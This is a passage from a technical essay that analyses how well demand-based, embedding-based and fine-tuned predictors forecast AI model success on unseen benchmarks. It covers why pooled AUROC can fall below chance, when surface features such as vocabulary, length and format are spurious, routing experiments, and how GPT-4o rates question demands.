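On unseen benchmarks, the demand-based predictor orders questions better than the fine-tuned one for all 15 models, but its lead is 0.106 for LLaMA 405B and only 0.006 for o1. The o1 lead is negligible, because the preprint's tables give no margins of error and the 20 benchmarks come from only nine papers. The demand-based predictor is still clearly better calibrated for o1, with a calibration error of 0.015 against 0.095.

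Zhou and colleagues offer two reasons why even the demand-based predictor gets worse on new benchmarks. First, the training benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, and a withheld benchmark such as the chemistry benchmark ChemLLMBench may require combinations that hardly occur elsewhere. Second, the collection has few questions that are hard enough for the best models, which still succeed fairly often at the highest demand level. Zhou and colleagues expect that training data with better coverage would raise scores on new benchmarks to the in-distribution level, but the experiment doesn't test this.

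Neither reason explains how a predictor could do worse than chance.

### A learned association can reverse

A predictor can do worse than chance on a new benchmark if a question feature that correlated with success in the training benchmarks correlates with failure in the new one. Suppose that in the training benchmarks, the subject model correctly answered 35% of questions with equations and 85% of those without. A simple predictor would output 0.35 for any question with equations and 0.85 for any other.

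The new benchmark has 100 questions. The 50 with equations are school exercises, and the model gets 40 of them right. The 50 without equations are about obscure points of law, and the model gets 20 right. Pairing each of the 60 successes with each of the 40 failures gives 2,400 pairs. In 1,200 of them, the success is on a school exercise and the failure is on a law question, and the failure has the higher prediction. In 200 pairs, the success is on a law question and the failure is on an exercise, and the success has the higher prediction. The remaining 1,000 pairs are ties and earn half credit, so the AUROC is (200 + 500) / 2,400, or 0.29.

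The same thing can happen to a whole benchmark. The collection contains SAT-Math, a set of problems from a US college-admissions test, and OmniMath, a set of Olympiad problems. Both are full of words like "triangle" and "integer". If a forest is trained on the easier problems, where such words go with success, it could put the Olympiad problems in the same groups as those training questions and give them high predictions, however hard they are. Averages of word lists are especially prone to this mistake because they leave out how the words combine into a problem.

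Zhou and colleagues take the steep falls of the GloVe and fine-tuned predictors as a sign that the demand-based predictor is less prone to overfitting to spurious features. This may well be right, but a score below 0.5 does not prove it.

### Pooling can reverse the ranking with no learned association at all

To test a predictor on 20 unseen benchmarks, researchers withhold each benchmark in turn, train on the other 19, and predict results for the withheld questions. If they pool these predictions to calculate a single AUROC, they compare predictions from different versions of the predictor, each trained on a different set of benchmarks. That can produce a score far below the chance level of 0.5 even if the predictor has learned nothing.

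Take benchmarks A and B from the previous section, with 100 questions each and base rates of 90% and 30%. This time the predictor ignores the question and outputs the average success rate in its training data. With A withheld, it trains on B and outputs 0.3 for every question in A. With B withheld, it trains on A and outputs 0.9 for every question in B. The easy benchmark gets the low prediction and the hard one gets the high prediction:

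| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Higher prediction | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | the failure | 0 |
| B | A | 30 × 10 = 300 | the success | 300 |
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | tie | 450 |
| B | B | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | tie | 1,050 |

The pooled AUROC is 1,800 / 9,600, or 0.19. This is 1 minus the 0.81 that a predictor scores when it is given each benchmark's base rate. Within each benchmark, the AUROC is still exactly 0.5.

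More benchmarks do not remove the effect. With $K$ benchmarks of equal size and base rates $b_1, \dots, b_K$ that add up to $S$, the prediction for benchmark $k$ is the average of all the others:

$$p_k = \frac{S - b_k}{K - 1}$$

For any $K$, a larger $b_k$ gives a smaller $p_k$, so the predictions rank the benchmarks in exactly the reverse order of their base rates. With ten benchmarks like A and ten like B, the base rates add up to 12. Each easy benchmark gets a prediction of 11.1 / 19, or 0.584, and each hard one gets 11.7 / 19, or 0.616. The predictions are now close together, but AUROC depends only on their order, so it is still 0.19.

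Real benchmarks differ in size. If a withheld benchmark makes up a share $s$ of all questions and has base rate $b$, and the model's accuracy on the whole collection is $M$, the average of the remaining questions is

$$p = M + \frac{s}{1-s}\,(M - b)$$

If the benchmark is easier than average, $M - b$ is negative and the prediction is below $M$. If it is harder than average, the prediction is above $M$. An easier-than-average benchmark therefore always gets a lower prediction than a harder-than-average one, whatever their sizes. Size determines how large the shift is, and it varies enormously here. The question counts on the project's website, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, run from 29 for a benchmark of word puzzles to 5,431 for MMLU-Pro, a third of the collection. (The site prints a subtotal of 5,631 for MMLU-Pro, but its 14 tasks add up to 5,431.)

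GPT-4o's accuracy on the collection is 0.713. As a made-up example, suppose it gets 80% of MMLU-Pro and 30% of OmniMath's 1,664 questions right. A predictor that returns the average accuracy on its training questions would output 0.67 when MMLU-Pro is held out and 0.76 when OmniMath is held out. Holding out the 29 word puzzles would shift the average by less than 0.002 in either direction.

The effect is weaker for a real predictor, which gives different scores to questions in the same benchmark. In the example of 20 equal benchmarks, suppose the predictions within each one are normally distributed around 0.584 or 0.616, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and are unrelated to whether the model succeeds. The gap of 0.03 between the averages then determines the order of far fewer pairs, and the pooled AUROC rises from 0.19 to 0.44. The effect could push a real predictor much lower than 0.44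 only if the withheld benchmarks were large or very different from the rest.

This reversal comes from the testing procedure, in which the training average changes depending on which benchmark is left out. It would not occur in normal use, where an operator trains a predictor once and applies it to all new questions. A predictor that returns its training average would then give questions from two new benchmarks the same score, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

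### Which explanation fits?

Zhou and colleagues measured AUROC and calibration error, but they don't say in the preprint's methods section whether they pooled the questions from all the withheld benchmarks or averaged a separate AUROC for each benchmark. The supplement to the *Nature* version suggests pooling. In its calibration plots for the in-distribution test, the bin counts for GPT-4o add up to 16,108 questions, so Zhou and colleagues must have combined the predictions from all ten rounds of training and testing. They may have handled the held-out tests in the same way. Separate scores would also have been a problem for the weakest models, because AUROC is undefined on a benchmark where a model has no successes, and Babbage-002 could easily have failed all 29 word puzzles.

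If the reported AUROC pools questions from all 20 benchmarks, reversed associations within individual benchmarks can't fully explain the result for GPT-4o. A benchmark of $n$ questions yields at most $n^2/4$ success-failure pairs, when the model gets half the questions right. Given the sizes of the 20 benchmarks, at most 10 million pairs fall within a single benchmark. GPT-4o's successes and failures form about 53 million pairs, so no more than 19% compare questions from the same benchmark. If the predictor ranked all of those wrongly and performed at chance on the rest, its AUROC would be 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.41, which is still above the reported 0.398. A pooled score of 0.398 therefore requires the predictor to do worse than chance when it compares questions from different benchmarks.

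Either mechanism could explain that. The predictor may have predicted high success rates for hard benchmarks because their vocabulary resembles that of easy ones, or the shifting training average may have lowered its predictions for easy benchmarks and raised them for hard ones. Both could also contribute, since a forest always returns averages of success rates from its training data.

The training-average effect is just as strong for a weak model as for a strong one. With base rates of 70% and 10% in place of 90% and 30%, the pooled AUROC is again 0.19. So if this effect is the main cause, it is not obvious why only the seven most accurate models end below 0.5. Some difference in how hard these particular benchmarks are for strong and weak models must also contribute, but the averages don't show what it is.

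Separate AUROCs for the 20 benchmarks would largely explain why the GloVe predictor scores below chance for GPT-4o. If its AUROC were close to 0.5 on every benchmark, the predictor would be uninformative about individual questions, and the score below chance would come entirely from comparisons between benchmarks. If it were well below 0.5 on several large benchmarks, this would be good evidence that learned associations reverse there. Small benchmarks would provide little evidence because their AUROCs vary widely by chance. If a model gets 20 of the 29 word puzzles right, a predictor that guesses at random will score between 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of cases. On MMLU-Pro, that range is only about 0.48 to 0.52.

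Running the same test on a predictor that always returns its training average would help separate the two causes of a reversal between benchmarks. Its pooled AUROC would show how low a score the procedure alone can produce on these 20 benchmarks. This takes almost no computation because it requires only each benchmark's base rate and number of questions.

Reversing the rankings of a predictor with an AUROC of 0.398 would give 0.602, but the operator would have to know in advance that the predictor will rank backwards. For the eight weaker subject models, reversing the GloVe predictor's rankings would make it worse. And if the backwards ranking comes from the shifting training average, reversing it would not help on a single new benchmark, because the predictor's ranking within that benchmark is random.

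### The other two predictors faced the same test

Uncertainty about pooling affects how to interpret the 0.480, but it doesn't explain the difference between the predictors. All three were trained on the same questions and tested on the same withheld benchmarks. When an easy benchmark is withheld, the average success rate in the training data falls by the same amount for the demand-based forest as for the GloVe forest. The demand-based forest still reached 0.826 for GPT-4o, against 0.398 for the GloVe forest. Since the two forests use the same learning method, the most plausible reason is that the 19 ratings contain information about difficulty that transfers to new benchmarks, and that GloVe averages contain much less of it. The fine-tuned model reached 0.740 for GPT-4o from the text alone, so the wording of a question must also contain some information that transfers, even if a GloVe average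 loses it.

In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also tested a random forest given only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5. Its average AUROC was 0.729 in-distribution, 0.704 with tasks withheld and 0.699 with benchmarks withheld. (The captions of the two held-out tables appear to be swapped, but the comparison scores in them show which test is which.) This single rough rating predicts much worse than GloVe on familiar benchmarks but much better on new ones.

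The supplement also contains feature sets that were never meant to measure difficulty in this way. One rates questions on Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that sorts learning goals into six levels, such as knowledge and analysis. On unseen benchmarks, forests trained on these ratings averaged 0.582, and they scored between 0.49 and 0.51 for o1 and the three larger DeepSeek models. Those four scores are close to chance even though the forests went through the same rotation of benchmarks, which suggests that the procedure alone doesn't push every weak predictor down to 0.4. This makes it somewhat more likely that misleading associations in the GloVe averages partly explain the below-chance scores. This evidence is indirect, though, because a forest given a single six-level rating for each question behaves differently from one given a long list of numbers.

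Pooling would also limit what the higher scores mean. If at least four-fifths of the pairs for GPT-4o compare questions from different benchmarks, a predictor could get much of its 0.826 by recognizing that Olympiad problems are harder than school problems. That is enough to forecast whether a model will do well or badly overall on a benchmark the predictor has never seen. But an operator who already knows that the new questions are all Olympiad problems needs to rank them by how likely the model is to solve each one, and a pooled AUROC gives very little indication of how well the predictor does this.

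## Which surface features mislead a predictor, and when is one spurious?

A surface feature is a property of a question's wording or presentation, such as its vocabulary, template, length or answer format. Text embeddings contain information about many surface features, and any of them can correlate with a model's success on the training benchmarks. Some of these correlations also hold on new benchmarks, because the feature makes questions easier or harder. Others are spurious. They exist only because of which questions the training benchmarks contain, and a predictor that relies on them will make errors on other benchmarks.

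### A definition

A feature is spurious when the probability of success given that feature differs between the training benchmarks and new ones. Write $S = 1$ if the subject model answers correctly, and $F = f$ if the feature has the value $f$, for instance "contains the word *triangle*". The feature is spurious if, for some value that occurs in both places,

$$P_{\text{train}}(S = 1 \mid F = f) \neq P_{\text{new}}(S = 1 \mid F = f)$$

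Whether a feature is spurious depends on the subject model and on both sets of benchmarks, so the same feature can be spurious for one new benchmark and harmless for another.

The two probabilities can differ even if the feature has no effect on the model at all. Suppose that success depends only on a question's demands $d$, so that among questions with the same demands, those with the word "triangle" are no harder than those without it. Then

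$$P(S = 1 \mid F = f) = \sum_{d} P(S = 1 \mid d)\; P(d \mid F = f)$$

The first term on the right describes the subject model, and the second describes the benchmark's mix of demands among questions with that feature. Say the model solves 95% of easy geometry problems and 30% of hard ones. If 90% of the training problems with "triangle" are easy, the model solves 88.5% of them. If only 10% are easy in a new benchmark, the same model solves 36.5%, even though its reaction to the word hasn't changed.

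A difference of this kind can harm a predictor's calibration alone or its ranking of questions as well. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of training questions that have some feature and 60% of those that don't. If these rates are 50% and 30% on the new benchmark, predictions based on the training rates are all 0.3 too high, but they still correctly rank the questions with the feature as easier. If the rates are 30% and 50% instead, the predicted ranking is also wrong.

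The definition is very strict when applied to one feature at a time. Even a good rating of how much arithmetic a question requires would count as spurious on a benchmark where every question also requires specialist legal knowledge, because the model would do worse there at each level of arithmetic. Applying the definition to all of a predictor's features together is more useful. If they include ratings for both arithmetic and legal knowledge, the probability of success given both ratings may stay about the same across benchmarks.

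### Same words, different demands

Two questions can differ by a single word and still be far apart in difficulty:

- What is the sum of the first 100 even numbers, starting from 2?
- What is the sum of the first 100 prime numbers, starting from 2?

Summing the first 100 positive even numbers takes one step, 100 × 101 = 10,100. Summing the first 100 primes has no such shortcut and requires finding every prime up to 541 and adding them, which gives 24,133. The two questions differ only in the word "even" or "prime", and each has 13 words, counting numerals, so the averages of their GloVe vectors differ by only a thirteenth of the difference between the vectors for those two words.

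The opposite also happens:

- A choir stands in 7 rows of 12 singers. How many people are singing?
- Each loaf needs 12 grams of yeast. How much yeast do 7 loaves need?

Both questions require one multiplication, 7 × 12, and no special knowledge. They share few words, so an embedding that reflects meaning should place them far apart, one near other texts about music and the other near recipes.

A nearest-neighbour predictor would treat the question about even numbers as evidence about the one on primes, and might never connect the choir question with the bread question. This does no harm if the training data contain plenty of questions like each of these four. But on a new benchmark, the predictor has to rely on the old questions with the closest wording.

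### How each feature becomes linked with success

Topic vocabulary becomes linked with success when the benchmarks on a topic are mostly easy or mostly hard for the subject model. Such links can be very unreliable, as GPT-4o's benchmark accuracies in the *Nature* version of Zhou and colleagues' study show. GPT-4o correctly answered 98.3% of the SAT questions, which include school mathematics, but only 59.0% of the Math benchmark and 34.4% of the Olympiad problems in OmniMath. It got 98.9% on Date Arithmetic and 71.2% on TempReason, although both are full of dates. In chemistry, it got 83.7% on SciBench, which contains college science problems, but 27.2% on ChemLLMBench. A predictor that had seen only one of these benchmarks in mathematics or chemistry could be wrong by more than 50 percentage points on another in the same subject.

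A template is a fixed sentence with slots for names or numbers, such as "What is ___ times ___?" Benchmark designers use templates to generate thousands of questions by program. If all the training questions with this template contain two-digit numbers, the template will be correlated with success, and the correlation will fail when a new benchmark fills the same slots with twelve-digit numbers. Looser similarities in style can mislead a predictor in the same way. For example, OlymMATH, a collection of Olympiad problems, has an easy and a hard version, and Zhou and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 61.8% of the easy version and 13.3% of the hard one.

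Longer questions can be harder or easier for a model. A long mathematics problem may need more steps than a short one, but a long reading question often includes the passage that contains the answer. MedCalcBench, for example, asks for medical calculations from patient notes. GPT-4o answered 88.0% of the questions correctly, far more than on OmniMath, whose problems are generally much shorter. A predictor trained only on these two benchmarks could learn to associate long questions with correct answers.

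Answer format is often the same throughout a benchmark, so it helps identify which benchmark a question came from. If the multiple-choice benchmarks in the training data are school exams and the open-ended ones are research problems, the multiple-choice format will correlate with success mainly because the exam questions are easier. A predictor that relies on this correlation would then predict high scores on a new benchmark of very hard multiple-choice questions.

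These features also occur together. School exams have their own vocabulary, typical length and format, and a random forest can identify the source much more reliably from all three than from any one. Removing one suspicious feature from the input may therefore not help, because the predictor can still identify the source from the others.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers found this problem in models that answer questions before anyone studied it in predictors. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) examines datasets in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers had written the second sentence of each pair. A simple classifier that saw only this second sentence still chose the right label about 67% of the time on one dataset and 53% on another, compared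 with about a third for guessing. Workers had often produced contradictions by adding words such as "nobody" or "never", so the classifier could use these words to predict the label.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. A well-known example is an image classifier that has learned to rely on the background, so it recognises cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach.

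*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), by Pacchiardi, Tešić and colleagues, looked for the same weakness in multiple-choice benchmarks made for large language models. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' body language.) Simple classifiers that used only short sequences of words scored well on several of these benchmarks without having the abilities the benchmarks were meant to test. The study also found evidence that language models may use such patterns.

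All three works are about features that reveal the right answer. A predictor of AI performance instead estimates whether a particular model will find that answer, and a feature can help it do so without revealing anything about the answer. The word "Olympiad" is good evidence that a weak model will fail, even though it doesn't help anyone solve the problem. Later work has moved to this second kind of shortcut, and the most direct measurements come from routing.

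### What embeddings retrieve when the source is missing

Torti and colleagues tested what happens to a question's neighbours when its whole source is absent from the training data. In their experiments on familiar sources, nearly all of a question's neighbours came from its own source. Using the same two collections, they removed each of RouterBench's seven sources and SPROUT's six in turn. For every question from the removed source, they found the 100 remaining questions with the most similar GTE embeddings.

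On average, a single other source supplied 78.4% of the neighbours on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT. A nearest-neighbour predictor of success therefore relies largely on the subject model's results on that one source. If the model succeeds on 90% of questions from that source and 50% of the rest, and the neighbours are otherwise a random sample, the prediction on RouterBench is about 0.81, however hard the new question is.

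This would be fine if the source that supplies most of the neighbours were also the most informative one. To check, the researchers tested each remaining source separately. They took its 100 questions closest to the new question (or all 80 of MT-Bench's) and used the average results on them to predict how well each candidate model would do. They then subtracted the average over all models from both the predictions and the true results, leaving only the differences between models, which a router needs. They counted the source with the smallest squared error as the best guide to the missing one.

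They repeated this at 13 settings for how much cost matters, giving 91 cases on RouterBench (7 × 13) and 78 on SPROUT (6 × 13). The best guide was also the source with the most neighbours in only 7 of the 91 cases and 21 of the 78. Picking one of the remaining sources at random would match the best guide in about 15 cases on each collection. The best guide's average rank by number of neighbours was 3.24 out of six on RouterBench and 3.21 out of five on SPROUT, compared with 3.5 and 3 for random rankings.

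Similarity therefore did about as badly as chance at picking the most useful source. But the cases come from only 13 missing sources, each counted at 13 settings, so they are far from independent, and the difference between 7 and 15 could easily be an accident. The count also doesn't show how much more useful the best source was than the one that supplied most of the neighbours. If the two were nearly equal, picking the wrong one would matter little.

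### What this does to routing

Relying on these neighbours lowers the router's utility, which Torti and colleagues again define as the reward minus the penalty times the answer's cost, averaged over 13 penalties. At a penalty of 150, a correct answer that costs one cent has a utility of −0.5, so a wrong answer that costs almost nothing would score higher.

On unseen sources, the router that uses the 100 nearest neighbours lost its whole advantage over always using the best single model. The router scored 0.6615 on RouterBench and 0.7529 on SPROUT, while always using the best single model, chosen from the training sources separately for each penalty, scored 0.6618 and 0.7575. On familiar sources, the router had been ahead by about 0.03 on each collection. The 95% intervals are about ±0.003 for each score. They reflect only which questions the researchers drew from these sources, so they don't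 measure how the router would do on other sources.

It would be wrong to conclude that the embeddings contain nothing useful about new sources. Other routing rules did better with exactly the same GTE embeddings:

| Rule | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Avengers-Pro | 0.6662 | 0.7439 |
| Small neural network | 0.6755 | 0.7564 |
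| Ridge regression | 0.6796 | 0.7674 |
| Family Adaptation | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |

Ridge regression fits a linear formula that predicts each model's utility from the numbers in the embedding. Family Adaptation, the researchers' own method, trains a classifier to recognise the training sources and uses its probabilities as weights. If the classifier gives a new question a 60% probability of coming from GSM8K and 40% from MBPP, each model's estimated reward is 60% of its average on GSM8K plus 40% of its average on MBPP. The method estimates costs the same way. It never compares the new question with individual training questions.

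A rule based entirely on resemblance to old sources does best on RouterBench, possibly because it can spread its weight over several sources, while the nearest neighbours mostly come from one. On SPROUT, its advantage over a single model is only 0.003. With the cost penalty at 0, no router in the comparison beat the best single model on unseen sources, so the improvements come from saving money, not from more correct answers.

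### One feature the neighbours often got wrong

Torti and colleagues also checked whether neighbours shared the new question's answer format. They classified each source as multiple-choice or free-form. On RouterBench, for example, MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande are multiple-choice, while GSM8K, MBPP and MT-Bench are free-form. After they removed the question's own source, 76.4% of its neighbours on RouterBench and 58.9% on SPROUT had the same format.

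Restricting the router to neighbours with the same format raised its utility from 0.6615 to 0.6974 on RouterBench, but only from 0.7529 to 0.7584 on SPROUT. Format probably matters here partly because it affects cost. A model can answer a multiple-choice question with one letter but may write a page for a mathematics problem. A router that learns costs from questions in a different format will misjudge which model offers better value.

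The restriction also changes which sources can supply neighbours. A GSM8K question can then draw only on the short programs of MBPP and the 80 requests in MT-Bench, so the improvement may come partly from the choice of sources. Still, on familiar sources this problem hardly arises, since most of a question's neighbours come from its own source and share its format automatically. The mismatch appears only when the source is gone. (The same paper finds that numbers from inside a language model match formats much better, which belongs to the later discussion of richer representations.)

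This experiment is direct evidence that similar embeddings can point to the wrong training data, but only for routing. A neighbour can lead a router to the wrong model and still give a fair idea of how hard the question is. It can also lead the router to the right model but give a poor idea of the difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues tested predictions of success itself, but their evidence is less direct. They infer from drops in AUROC that the two text-based predictors overfit to spurious features, but they don't identify those features. Their experiment shows that something the predictors learned failed to transfer, but not whether it was vocabulary, length, format or a combination.

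### When a surface feature really changes difficulty

The number of answer options is clearly a surface feature, since an examiner can change it without touching the question. It also affects the chance of success. Suppose a model knows the answer with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of $k$ options at random. Then

$$P(S = 1) = p + \frac{1 - p}{k}$$

A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will get 55% right with four options, 46% with ten, and 40% if it has to write the answer itself. This effect should carry over to new benchmarks because it comes from the arithmetic of guessing.

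Length has a real effect when a longer question requires more work. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if all ten are right. The additions are no harder together, but each one is another chance to make an error. A model that gets each addition right 98% of the time, independently, will get all ten right 82% of the time, and all the additions in a set of fifty right only 36% of the time.

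The formula with "triangle" assumed that the feature makes no difference once the demands are fixed. That assumption fails for the number of answer options, which changes the chance of guessing correctly even when the demands are fixed. This effect transfers to new benchmarks. The number of options also correlates with success because different kinds of benchmark use different formats, and that correlation may not transfer. Keeping the feature lets a predictor account for guessing, but it also brings in the less reliable correlation.

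Zhou and colleagues' answer is to rate these influences separately from the abilities and knowledge a question requires. They call the three ratings extraneous:

- **Atypicality** runs from common to unique questions, on the same scale of 0 to 5 or more as the other demands. Its purpose is to capture contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the question or something very similar in training and can answer from memory.
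- **Volume** runs from small to large, and the researchers based its levels on the time a task takes. It covers what they call amalgamation, where a designer makes a question harder by packing many simple things into it.
- **Unguessability** runs from 0, where the question itself gives away the answer, to 100, where guessing is hopeless. It covers funnelling, which means changing a question's difficulty through the number of options or the quality of the wrong ones. A question with four equally plausible options should be somewhere near 75.

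A question's word count can misrepresent its volume, the time it takes to answer. "List the first 500 primes" is short but takes a long time, while a long story can end in a question that takes seconds. Atypicality is even harder to judge from the text, because a rater sees only the question and not the subject model's training data. The rating is at best a guess about whether that data included something similar.

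### Predicting with only these three ratings, and without them

Zhou and colleagues trained their random forest once on the three extraneous ratings alone and once on the other 16. The table shows the average AUROCs, again weighted by the subject models' accuracy, and includes the preprint's GloVe predictor for comparison.

| Input to the random forest | In-distribution | Task-held-out | Benchmark-held-out |
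|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Without the three extraneous ratings | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only the three extraneous ratings | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| GloVe embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

Scores for how common, bulky and guessable a question is predict AI performance less well than GloVe embeddings do on familiar benchmarks, but much better on new ones. So information about presentation can transfer to new benchmarks, at least when a rater has separated it from the topic.

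When whole benchmarks are held out of training, the three ratings alone keep about 60% of their advantage over chance, compared with 71% for the other 16 and 73% for all 19. Their calibration error rises from 0.006 to 0.089, about twice the 0.042 for the other 16. We would expect this if the three ratings predict success partly by identifying which benchmark a question comes from. For example, unguessability will be nearly constant within a benchmark that always uses four options, so it can separate that benchmark from an open-ended one but can't rank the questions within it. If the reported AUROCs pool all the benchmarks, as seems likely, much of the 0.644 could come from comparing questions from different benchmarks.

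Removing the three ratings lowers performance on unseen benchmarks by only 0.016, even though they predict fairly well on their own. Zhou and colleagues conclude that other ratings can compensate for them. The correlations in the *Nature* version fit this explanation for atypicality and volume, which are strongly correlated with other demands, but not for unguessability. For instance, unusual questions also tend to require more abstraction, so a forest without the atypicality rating can still recover much of its information from other ratings.

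The same correlations make it harder to explain why these ratings work. Zhou and colleagues take their predictive power as a sign that contamination, amalgamation and funnelling account for a large share of success on existing benchmarks. This is quite plausible for funnelling, because unguessability is largely independent of the other ratings, but the case is weaker for contamination. Models may fail unusual questions because they have never seen them or because such questions are also harder in other ways, and a forest given only the three ratings can't distinguish these explanations.

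The averages also hide a large difference between subject models in how much the three ratings help. On unseen benchmarks, the ratings alone score 0.741 for GPT-4o and 0.739 for LLaMA 405B, but at most 0.620 for any of the six reasoning models. Removing the ratings lowers the score from the preprint's 0.826 to 0.790 for GPT-4o, and from the preprint's 0.818 to 0.770 for LLaMA 405B. For the reasoning models, removing the ratings changes the score by at most 0.013, and raises it for three of the six.

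One explanation is that a model with a long chain of thought can work through a bulky question piece by piece, so volume matters less. In a separate analysis, Zhou and colleagues measured how much worse the forest predicted after they shuffled one rating's values among the questions. Volume was the seventh most important rating for the LLaMA models and the tenth for the OpenAI models, but it was not in the top ten for the DeepSeek reasoning models. This is suggestive at best, since the families differ in many other ways. If this explanation is right, even a surface feature that affects difficulty can stop being useful when the subject model changes.

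Zhou and colleagues note that two very similar phrasings can lead a model to different answers even though they would typically receive the same 19 ratings. An embedding could in principle capture such a difference, but a predictor would need many examples of the same demands in different words to learn it, and benchmarks rarely provide them.

The most direct way to find out how much of a feature's link with success is causal is to change the feature and leave the rest of the question alone. Suppose a subject model scores 46% on the ten-option benchmarks in the training data and 80% on the four-option ones. Researchers could delete six wrong options from each ten-option question and run the model again. If its score rises to about 55%, as the guessing formula predicts, the number of options accounts for only 9 points of the 34-point gap. The other 25 come from differences in the questions,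 and a predictor that attributes them to the format will overestimate the model's score on a new four-option benchmark with hard questions.

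## How do demand ratings work, and why do they transfer better?

A demand-based predictor works from 19 numbers per question instead of the question's text. GPT-4o rates how much of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge the question requires, and the remaining number measures how hard the answer is to guess. On benchmarks absent from training, this predictor had an average AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.480 for the one that used GloVe embeddings. The ratings may transfer better because they measure difficulty and the embeddings mostly don't. The reason could also be that the ratings contain the judgement of GPT-4o, a far more capable program than GloVe, or that the predictor has so few inputs.

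### How GPT-4o rates a question

Eleven of the 18 demands are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and picking out relevant information. Five are kinds of knowledge, covering everyday knowledge and the applied, formal, natural and social sciences. The last two are atypicality, which is how unusual a question is, and volume, which is how long it takes. Zhou and colleagues started from seven broad abilities in a scheme that Tolan and colleagues used in 2021 to study AI in the workplace. That scheme recorded only whether a task needs an ability. Zhou and colleagues split three of the seven into narrower abilities, added the kinds of knowledge, and gave every demand a scale from 0, for none, to 5 or more.

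Each scale has a written rubric. It describes the demand in general and then each of the six levels, with three example questions per level. GPT-4o applied all 18 rubrics to all 16,108 questions, which makes 289,944 ratings. The questions below give a sense of one scale, quantitative reasoning:

| Level | A question at this level |
|---|---|
| 0 | Where will Sally look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away? |
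| 1 | A short, easy question about a population |
| 2 | A medical question about a 58-year-old patient that needs some calculation |
| 3 | The distance between the centroids of a triangle and its mirror image across one side |
| 4 | Many of the problems in the hard version of OlymMATH |
| 5 | Whether some polynomial in three variables has exactly the non-square whole numbers as its positive values |

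A level should mean the same thing in every rubric. Zhou and colleagues define it by the size of the group of people needed to find someone who can answer. At level $l$, a group of $10^l$ people has more than a 95% chance of including at least one such person. If each person succeeds with probability $p$, this means

$$1 - (1 - p)^{10^l} > 0.95$$

which requires $p$ to be at least 26% at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3.

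Some ratings look too high by this definition. One question asks for the new length of a picture, 4 cm wide and 6 cm long, after it is enlarged to a width of 10 cm. Both GPT-4o and the human raters put it at level 2 for knowledge of formal sciences. That would mean fewer than 26% of people can work out the answer, 15 cm, which seems low for a school problem. But a predictor doesn't need the levels to match the definition exactly, as long as a level 2 question in one benchmark is about as hard as a level 2 question in another.

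The last step is to train a random forest for each subject model on the ratings and unguessability scores, which takes about four seconds on a laptop chip.

### How ratings can explain a failure

The 58-year-old patient appears again in the supplement to the *Nature* version, where Zhou and colleagues print all 18 ratings for the question:

| Rating | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Applied sciences |
| 4 | Natural sciences |
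| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, volume |
| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one knows |
| 0 | Abstraction, modelling other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social sciences |

A hypothetical small model might have correctly answered only 15% of the training questions that have high applied-science ratings and hard-to-guess answers. Trees in its forest that split on those two numbers will group the patient question with these training questions and return about 0.15. If most of the trees do something similar, the forest predicts failure.

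To explain the prediction, Zhou and colleagues compare the ratings with the model's abilities on the same scales. They estimate each ability from the questions on which no other demand is rated higher, of which there are 3,785 for knowledge of natural sciences. They fit a falling curve to the model's success rate at each level and define the ability as the level where the curve crosses 50%. LLaMA 405B's natural-science ability is 4.3, so the patient question's natural-science rating of 4 is just within its ability.

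Suppose the small model has an ability of 2 in applied sciences and 4 in everything else. The question's applied-science demand is three levels above the model's ability, while its other demands are all within the model's abilities. If the model fails, the likely reason is missing medical knowledge, not the arithmetic. Adding the necessary medical facts to the question would test this, since it should lower the applied-science rating and raise the model's chance of success.

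A stronger model may easily answer the same question. The question appears to come from MedCalcBench, where GPT-4o got 88.0% right, so a rating of 5 predicts failure only for models with much lower ability.

The forest doesn't use this comparison. It outputs a probability, and a person has to compare the demands with the abilities separately to find a reason. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that predicts directly from the gaps between abilities $a_i$ and demands $d_i$, without training a classifier:

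$$\text{prediction} = \left(\frac{1}{19}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{18} \sigma(a_i - d_i)^{r} + g^{r}\right]\right)^{1/r}$$

$\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ converts each gap into a probability, $g$ is the chance of guessing the answer, and $r$ sets how much the lowest values count. The best setting tried, $r = 0.25$, gave an average AUROC of 0.757, apparently on the same questions used to estimate the abilities.

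The formula ranks questions fairly well, but one missing ability isn't enough to make it predict failure. If the patient question is impossible to guess, the formula gives the small model a 0.62 chance of success. Raising the model's applied-science ability from 2 to 4 increases that chance only to 0.66, because the other 18 terms stay the same. A single missing ability can therefore be a plausible explanation for a failure even when the formula predicts success.

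### Do people give the same ratings?

Five of the study's authors rated 900 cases, 50 for each of the 18 demands. They then used the Delphi method, in which raters compare and revise their answers to reach a consensus. Finally, they compared GPT-4o's ratings with the result.

They measured agreement with an index called $r_{WG}$, which compares how much the ratings vary with how much random ratings would:

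$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the ratings}}{\text{variance of random ratings}}$$

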